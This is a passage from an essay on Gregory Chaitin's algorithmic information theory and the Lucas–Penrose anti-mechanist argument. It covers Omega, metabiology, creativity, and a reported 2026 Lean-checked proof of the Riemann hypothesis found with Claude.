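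If mechanism is true, each person has a Chaitin bound too. Showing that people have no such bound would require evidence that they can certify complexities that no program of their size could. Judging that a long series of coin tosses is almost certainly complex is not such evidence, because a program can do the same calculation.

### What would separate minds from machines

Suppose a program of 10^16 bits could simulate a person, memories included. A person who reliably certified that particular strings have complexities well above 10^16 bits would refute this form of mechanism. But such a string would have to be about 10^16 bits long, or more than a petabyte. Reading it at 1,000 bits a second would take some 300,000 years, so no actual person could get anywhere near the level of complexity at which Chaitin's theorem could be used to distinguish minds from machines.

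Asking for digits of Omega would be a more practical test. If a person could give the first thousand digits for a simple machine, that would be strong evidence of something uncomputable, since no physical computation could have found them in the time available. It would not contradict the theorem, because a brain-sized program could have those digits stored in it. Observers could catch an error if a program halted when the digits implied that it would not, but they could never confirm all the digits by running programs.

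Legg and Hutter suggest a different test. If somebody proved an upper limit on the universal intelligence of feasible machines, and humans scored above it, then humans would have some incomputable element, "perhaps consciousness". They know of no such limit. A limit on programs in general cannot be lower than AIXI's score, because a program can store AIXI's choices for the first m steps in a finite table, and its score gets arbitrarily close to AIXI's as m grows. A lower limit would have to apply to programs of restricted size or speed, so a human score above it might only mean that the brain is larger or faster than the restriction allows.

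Hutter has called Penrose's argument "clever and nearly convincing" but does not name the loopholes he sees in it. He sees no need for uncomputable physics, because the part of the world that matters to humans seems mainly computable. Penrose's position requires such physics, and he conjectures that a future theory of quantum gravity will contain uncomputable processes that the brain uses. Legg and Hutter point out that no known physical law is uncomputable, and that an ordinary computer could, with enough time, calculate anything a quantum computer can.

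### Machines that find proofs

Penrose's 1989 book also implied that computers would never achieve what human understanding can. Penrose expected machines to fail because of something about Gödel's theorem and self-reference that no program could capture. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, writes that AI now outperforms most humans at most intellectual tasks that are well-defined enough to judge. According to Aaronson, nobody had to build self-reference into these systems, which learned to discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people through the same training that lets them discuss plate tectonics.

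This counts heavily against the forecast but not against the argument, because an idealized mind might surpass every program in principle even if programs surpass actual people at nearly everything. Aaronson also leaves open whether consciousness depends on exotic physics. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists the Lucas–Penrose argument among the objections to the idea that computers could be conscious. The argument's premises concern what people can prove, so any conclusion about experience would require a further step.

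AI-written proofs bear more directly on creativity. One example is the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and released in November 2026. Checking every possible text in turn would in practice never reach a long proof. Finding one takes good guesses about which ideas to try, and mathematicians call such guesses creative when people make them. It is hard to argue that machines cannot be creative in mathematics unless one defines creativity as something only people have.

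These proofs do not refute Penrose, however, because each lies within one formal system. Proof-checking software works from fixed axioms and rules, and Penrose never denied that a machine can reach theorems that follow from given axioms. The dispute is about the ability to recognize that the whole system is sound. Programs can already do this for weaker systems. For example, a program working in set theory can prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and hence that the Gödel sentence of arithmetic is true. No one has shown that either programs or people can do it for the strongest system they could ever use.

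In the 2021 interview, Marks proposed to judge creativity by the Lovelace test, which he credits to Selmer Bringsjord. A program passes if it does something beyond the intent or explanation of its programmer, and Marks believed that none had. Whether today's systems pass depends on what counts as an explanation. The developers of a general-purpose model do not intend any particular proof and usually cannot explain how the model arrived at it, so on a natural reading these systems pass. If it is enough to explain that training adjusted the model until it produced such results, no program can pass. An editorial note on the same page sets a stricter test, requiring that the computer act "independently of its programming". No working computer does that, so failing this version is not evidence that a computer lacks creativity.

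### Undecidability and the theory of everything

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) apply Gödel's and Chaitin's theorems to physics in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They treat a complete theory of quantum gravity as a formal system. From the two theorems and Alfred Tarski's proof that such a system cannot define its own notion of truth, they conclude that no wholly algorithmic theory can describe all of reality. They then add an "external truth predicate", a set of axioms that no program can list and that certifies truths the system cannot prove. They infer that the universe cannot be a simulation, since a simulation is an algorithm.

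They misstate Chaitin's theorem, writing that every sentence whose complexity exceeds a certain bound is undecidable. This repeats the mistake in Chaitin's early remark about ten pounds of axioms, and the theorem "n = n" refutes both. They also assume that the Lucas–Penrose argument shows that human understanding reaches beyond formal proof. Their truth predicate adds no support for this, because they define it to contain whatever the formal system leaves out.

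Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment written as a personal project, identifies a more basic error. In John Conway's Game of Life, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on or off at each step. The game can imitate any computer, so no program can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. Yet a laptop can run the game, because it can work out each step without answering that question. In the same way, a computer could run a universe even if nobody could prove everything about that universe's long-term behaviour. Ruling out a simulation would require finding a physical process whose next step depends on the solution to an undecidable problem.

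Faizal and colleagues cite undecidable problems from physics. One result shows that no algorithm can decide, for every quantum material of a certain kind, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But that result concerns an infinite family of idealized, infinitely large materials, and it does not identify any finite piece of matter whose behaviour a computer could not simulate.

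The paper also has supporters. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, calls it brave and highly original, and proposes that human consciousness is a local form of an understanding that underlies nature. Khan has written papers with Faizal and is thanked in the paper for discussions, so he is not an independent judge. Mind Matters' *Physicists* (2025) welcomes the conclusion and calls the idea that information underlies the universe compatible with intelligent design, which Krauss has long opposed. Neither piece answers Redden's objection.

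## What Chaitin says about machines, minds and creativity

In 1982 Chaitin reached nearly the opposite conclusion about AI from Lucas and Penrose. He wrote that Gödel's theorem is "not an obstacle to a practical AI" based on formal logic, and he credited the computer scientists John McCarthy and Jacob Schwartz with making him realize this. He expected such an AI to be "an intelligent proof checker". Gottfried Leibniz and David Hilbert had dreamed of settling disputes by calculation, and Chaitin thought mathematicians had been wrong to give up on this because of Gödel's theorem. He wanted somebody to formalize all of college mathematics, so that a computer could check textbooks not much longer than ordinary ones. He also asked whether any physical phenomenon computes something uncomputable, as Penrose's theory requires, but left the question open.

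Chaitin concluded from incompleteness that mathematicians should be more willing to add new axioms, since every system of axioms leaves some truths out. He thought they should choose axioms as physicists choose laws, for their usefulness and the evidence in their favour. Gödel had proposed much the same, arguing that an axiom could be justified by giving short proofs of results that mathematicians can also check without it. Chaitin's example was the Riemann hypothesis, which he thought number theorists had already come close to treating as an axiom.

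### The Riemann hypothesis as an axiom

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Chaitin returned to it in June 2003 in *Thoughts on the Riemann Hypothesis*, an essay on the website of the Mathematical Association of America. He named it and the conjecture P ≠ NP as the two best candidates for a new axiom. P ≠ NP implies that some problems are far harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Chaitin asked "What if there is no proof?" in response to the view of most mathematicians that both conjectures simply needed more work.

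Nobody could have answered him by proving the hypothesis undecidable, because that would also have proved it true. If the hypothesis were false, a long enough calculation would find a zero in the wrong place and refute it. So if the axioms can neither prove nor refute it, no such zero exists. Chaitin concluded that mathematicians could not demand a proof of undecidability before adopting the axiom, and that the need for the axiom "must remain a matter of faith".

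He also discussed a case in which computational evidence was misleading. Carl Friedrich Gauss conjectured that the logarithmic integral always overestimates the number of primes up to x. This held in every case that anyone had computed, but John Littlewood proved that it must eventually fail. The first known upper bound on where it fails was too large for anyone to write out its digits. Chaitin said only that he did not believe this undermines computational evidence in general. Gödel's criterion offers a better reply, because it requires many different consequences that mathematicians can check separately, not just a long run of confirmed cases.

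In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the proof checker Lean and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the day after its release. Lean uses a fixed foundation somewhat stronger than ZFC, which its developers did not choose with this problem in mind, so the hypothesis did not need a new axiom. Chaitin had never claimed that it did, and the 2003 essay suggests a route to a proof, through a function whose signs behave much like coin tosses. But the long failure to find a proof made his question compelling, and in this case the failure meant only that the proof was hard to find.

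The evidence for the Riemann hypothesis turned out to be good. That supports Chaitin's view that mathematicians can have strong reasons to believe something they cannot prove, but it doesn't show that they should call it an axiom. When someone asked Chaitin what they would gain by doing so, he thought this was beside the point and that the real question was where new mathematical knowledge comes from. The outcome rather favours the questioner, because number theorists had already proved many results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". This gave them the consequences while keeping the assumption explicit, and the 2026 proof turned all of these results into unconditional theorems at once.

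The proof does not affect Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, because the Riemann hypothesis is not a statement about the complexity of a particular string. It does weaken the impression, encouraged by the 1982 paper, that incompleteness is "natural and widespread" in the mathematics people care about. That paper relied on counting arguments and gave no natural example. In *Philosophical Mathematics* (2023), Chaitin wrote that there is "only one" good example of a non-artificial question that the usual axioms leave open, Georg Cantor's continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets. By then, his example of a new axiom was projective determinacy, which guarantees that one player has a winning strategy in each of a large class of infinite games. It suits his argument better than the Riemann hypothesis did, because ZFC cannot prove it (unless ZFC is inconsistent) and set theorists have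 accepted it for its consequences.

Chaitin's 1982 hope for machine-checked mathematics has largely come true, though in a different form. He imagined an AI built out of formal logic. Claude is a neural network that learned from text, and a separate program, Lean, uses formal logic to check the result. The first version of the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was also nothing like the compact textbooks Chaitin had in mind. It had 17 million lines, which would fill 425,000 pages at 40 lines a page. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports successful checks of a version with 76,000 lines, or about 1,900 pages.

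### The creativity paradox

Mind Matters titled its 2021 interview with Chaitin "Why Human Creativity Is Not Computable", but Chaitin does not say this in the interview. When Marks asked about Penrose, Chaitin recalled meeting him at a conference in Cambridge and asking whether he thought machines could not equal people because people have "a divine spark". Penrose, apparently a little annoyed, answered "Not at all." Chaitin did not say whether he himself believed in such a spark.

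Chaitin described a paradox that makes creativity look hard to program. Once people know how to do something, it no longer counts as creative. If somebody writes a program for it, it becomes mechanical, and the frontier between what is creative and what isn't "just moves a little forward".

The claim that nobody can knowingly program creativity follows from defining creativity as whatever nobody knows how to do, so it doesn't show what machines can do. Under this definition, whether something is creative depends on what observers know. If neuroscientists worked out exactly how mathematicians' brains find proofs, the mathematicians would stop being creative, although they would go on finding the same proofs. And a machine could count as creative whenever its developers cannot explain its proofs.

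Within a week of the news about the Riemann hypothesis, a fellow researcher told Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, because no AI has independently come up with a question on a par with that one. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts. Still, asking good questions is a real ability, and somebody could fix a test for it in advance and see whether a machine passes. No such test is possible if creativity is defined as "what we don't know how to program".

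Chaitin compared his paradox to an old one about numbers, in which the smallest uninteresting number would be interesting because it is the smallest. His incompleteness theorem came from a similar paradox, but only after he replaced a vague word with an exact measure, K(x). He has no such measure for creativity. He suggested to Marks that one might prove theorems about creativity without getting a recipe for it, just as he can prove that most strings are random but cannot be certain of any individual example.

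That idea is coherent, but it gives no reason to think machines cannot be creative. Coin tosses produce random strings without any such proof, and a program might likewise produce creative work without anyone having a method that guarantees it.

*An Algorithmic God* (Chaitin, 2015) credits the logician Emil Post with recognizing that incompleteness makes mathematics creative. Post gave "creative" an exact meaning, and the set of halting programs is creative in that sense. Given any system that correctly identifies some programs as never halting, a fixed procedure can construct another program that never halts and that the system misses. That procedure is itself a computer program, so a machine can go beyond any given system, but it cannot produce a complete list of the programs that never halt.

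### Programs that evolve

Chaitin's own attempt at a theory of creativity is metabiology, a deliberately simple model of evolution that he described to Marks as a "toy model" and a controversial first step. The model has one organism at a time, which is a program that prints a whole number. The larger the number, the fitter the organism. A mutation is also a program, which takes the current organism as its input and prints a new one. Mutations are chosen by coin tosses, so a particular mutation of n bits has probability 2^(−n). The new organism replaces the old one only if it prints a larger number.

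One way to measure progress is to count the mutations needed to reach a number larger than the running time of every halting program of up to N bits. Any program that prints such a number must be about N bits long, because the number could be used to solve the halting problem for all programs of up to N bits. Blind search, which picks a new random program each time, therefore needs on the order of 2^N tries.

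Evolution can do much better because each number it reaches stores information about Omega. Suppose the current organism prints n. The terms for programs of up to n bits that halt within n steps add up to a total below Omega. A mutation can create an organism that runs more programs, for longer, until the total has risen by 2^(−k), and then prints the number of steps it needed. If Omega is high enough, the new organism halts and prints a number larger than n. Otherwise it runs forever and the old organism survives.

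If a designer tries k = 1, 2, 3, ..., N in order, each attempt at least halves the largest possible gap between the total and Omega. After N mutations the gap is at most 2^(−N), and every program of up to N bits that will ever halt has done so. Random evolution has to wait for these mutations to occur by chance. The number k takes only slightly more than log k bits to write, so, up to constant factors, the wait for each mutation is slightly more than k tries and the total is between N² and N³. For N = 1,000, that means about 10^301 tries for blind search, between a million and a billion for evolution, and 1,000 for design.

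However, if the fixed code of such a mutation took up 500 bits, that constant would make every wait 2^500 times longer. The result describes how the number of tries grows with N, and would not make the process practical.

The bigger problem is identifying new organisms that would run forever. This is the halting problem, so Chaitin gives the model a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves it. He accepts an interpretation by his wife, the philosopher of science Virginia Chaitin, that the oracle corresponds to the environment in Darwin's theory because the new information comes from it. But elsewhere in *Philosophical Mathematics* he writes that evolution in the model is driven by "intrinsic, endogenous creativity" and not by adaptation to the environment. It is hard to see how both can be right. The oracle also differs from a real environment, which tests organisms in a finite time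 and cannot reject one for containing a computation that would never end.

Metabiology resembles the possibility that worried Hutter, that evolution might have written something like Omega into our genes. Chaitin's organisms do accumulate digits of Omega, but only because the oracle keeps supplying them. If time limits replaced the oracle, a computer could run the model, and the numbers would grow no faster than the time limits allowed. The model needs something uncomputable because its chosen target outgrows every computable function. This is no evidence that biological evolution or human creativity contains anything uncomputable.

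Chaitin makes modest claims for the model. In 2015 he called it an "embryonic theory" that beautiful theorems would justify. In 2023 he admitted that the title of his book about it, *Proving Darwin*, was an exaggeration, and explained that commercial publishers want to sell books.

### Sympathy for the anti-mechanists

Chaitin is sympathetic to people who deny that humans are machines. In Mind Matters' *The Chaitin Interview III*, also from 2021, he said that he did not much appreciate the fashionable view that "we're machines" and will become obsolete. He thought that computers might take over uninteresting tasks, but that "human beings will always be better at creativity, at doing art".

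His reasons came from existing software, not from Omega. He thought WolframAlpha, a program that answers mathematical and factual questions, was a genuine AI but not a creative one, because a talented team had done all the work of extending it. He said proof checkers were improving but were "not doing wonderful new mathematics". Both descriptions were fair for the software he had in mind, but the second no longer applies to AI in general. Marks, not Chaitin, brought up algorithmic information theory, remarking that his center uses it to argue that some things will always be beyond machines. Chaitin neither endorsed nor disputed this.

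He went further a year later in a blurb for Marks's *Non-Computable You* (2022), which argues that AI will never be creative or understand anything. Chaitin asked whether human beings are obsolete and called the book "a well-reasoned rebuttal". This is real public support for an anti-mechanist book. But the claim he singled out for rebuttal was that people are obsolete, and one can reject that while believing that some program could match a human mind. According to Mind Matters' *Gregory Chaitin’s New Books About Math Make It Actual Fun* (2024), he reads the site regularly and has endorsed other books by its writers and their colleagues. That is evidence of friendly relations more than of agreement with any particular argument.

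Chaitin's metaphysics fits badly with anti-mechanism, the view that minds surpass every program. He rejects materialism, and in *Philosophical Mathematics* he considers a world in which mind and information come first and matter is a by-product. But he sums up this "digital philosophy" as "All is algorithm, God is a programmer!", and if everything is an algorithm, so are human minds. He treats the idea as speculation, and told Marks in Mind Matters' *The Chaitin Interview V* that he likes to "toy with" it. Still, an anti-mechanist would have little reason to find it attractive.

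He has kept a similar distance from the tradition that led to AIXI, even though he asked for formal definitions of intelligence in 1982. In the 2015 essay he wrote that Solomonoff was interested in inference, AI and machine learning, while his own main interest was incompleteness. He told Marks that the theory had been "purely philosophical" for him, and that Solomonoff's more practical aims had looked very difficult. Hutter and Legg pursued Solomonoff's purpose with a measure that Chaitin helped to create. Neither the 2015 essay nor the 2023 book mentions AIXI or universal intelligence.

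Chaitin's tone changes in *Philosophical Mathematics*, dated 20 December 2023. In the last chapter, he calls neural networks "a momentous paradigm shift". The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used to provoke people by saying that humans are creating a silicon-based form of life to replace them, and Chaitin wrote that the success of neural networks had made this "a real possibility". He hoped it would not happen, and wondered whether a direct link between brains and computers might lead to a partnership instead. For further reading, he listed Marks's book and Mo Gawdat's *Scary Smart*, a popular warning about AI.

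Chaitin also asked whether people could understand what a superintelligence discovered. Explaining it to them might be like lecturing an ant on Goethe's *Faust*. He also borrowed Virginia Chaitin's comparison to a mind with one oracle trying to follow a mind with a more powerful one. This can only be an analogy, because an AI running on an ordinary computer has no oracle. Anti-mechanists use the same mathematics to argue that humans have an uncomputable advantage over machines, but in Chaitin's comparison the machine has the stronger oracle. He wrote this almost three years before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, when he could still regard machines that outdo mathematicians as a matter for the future.
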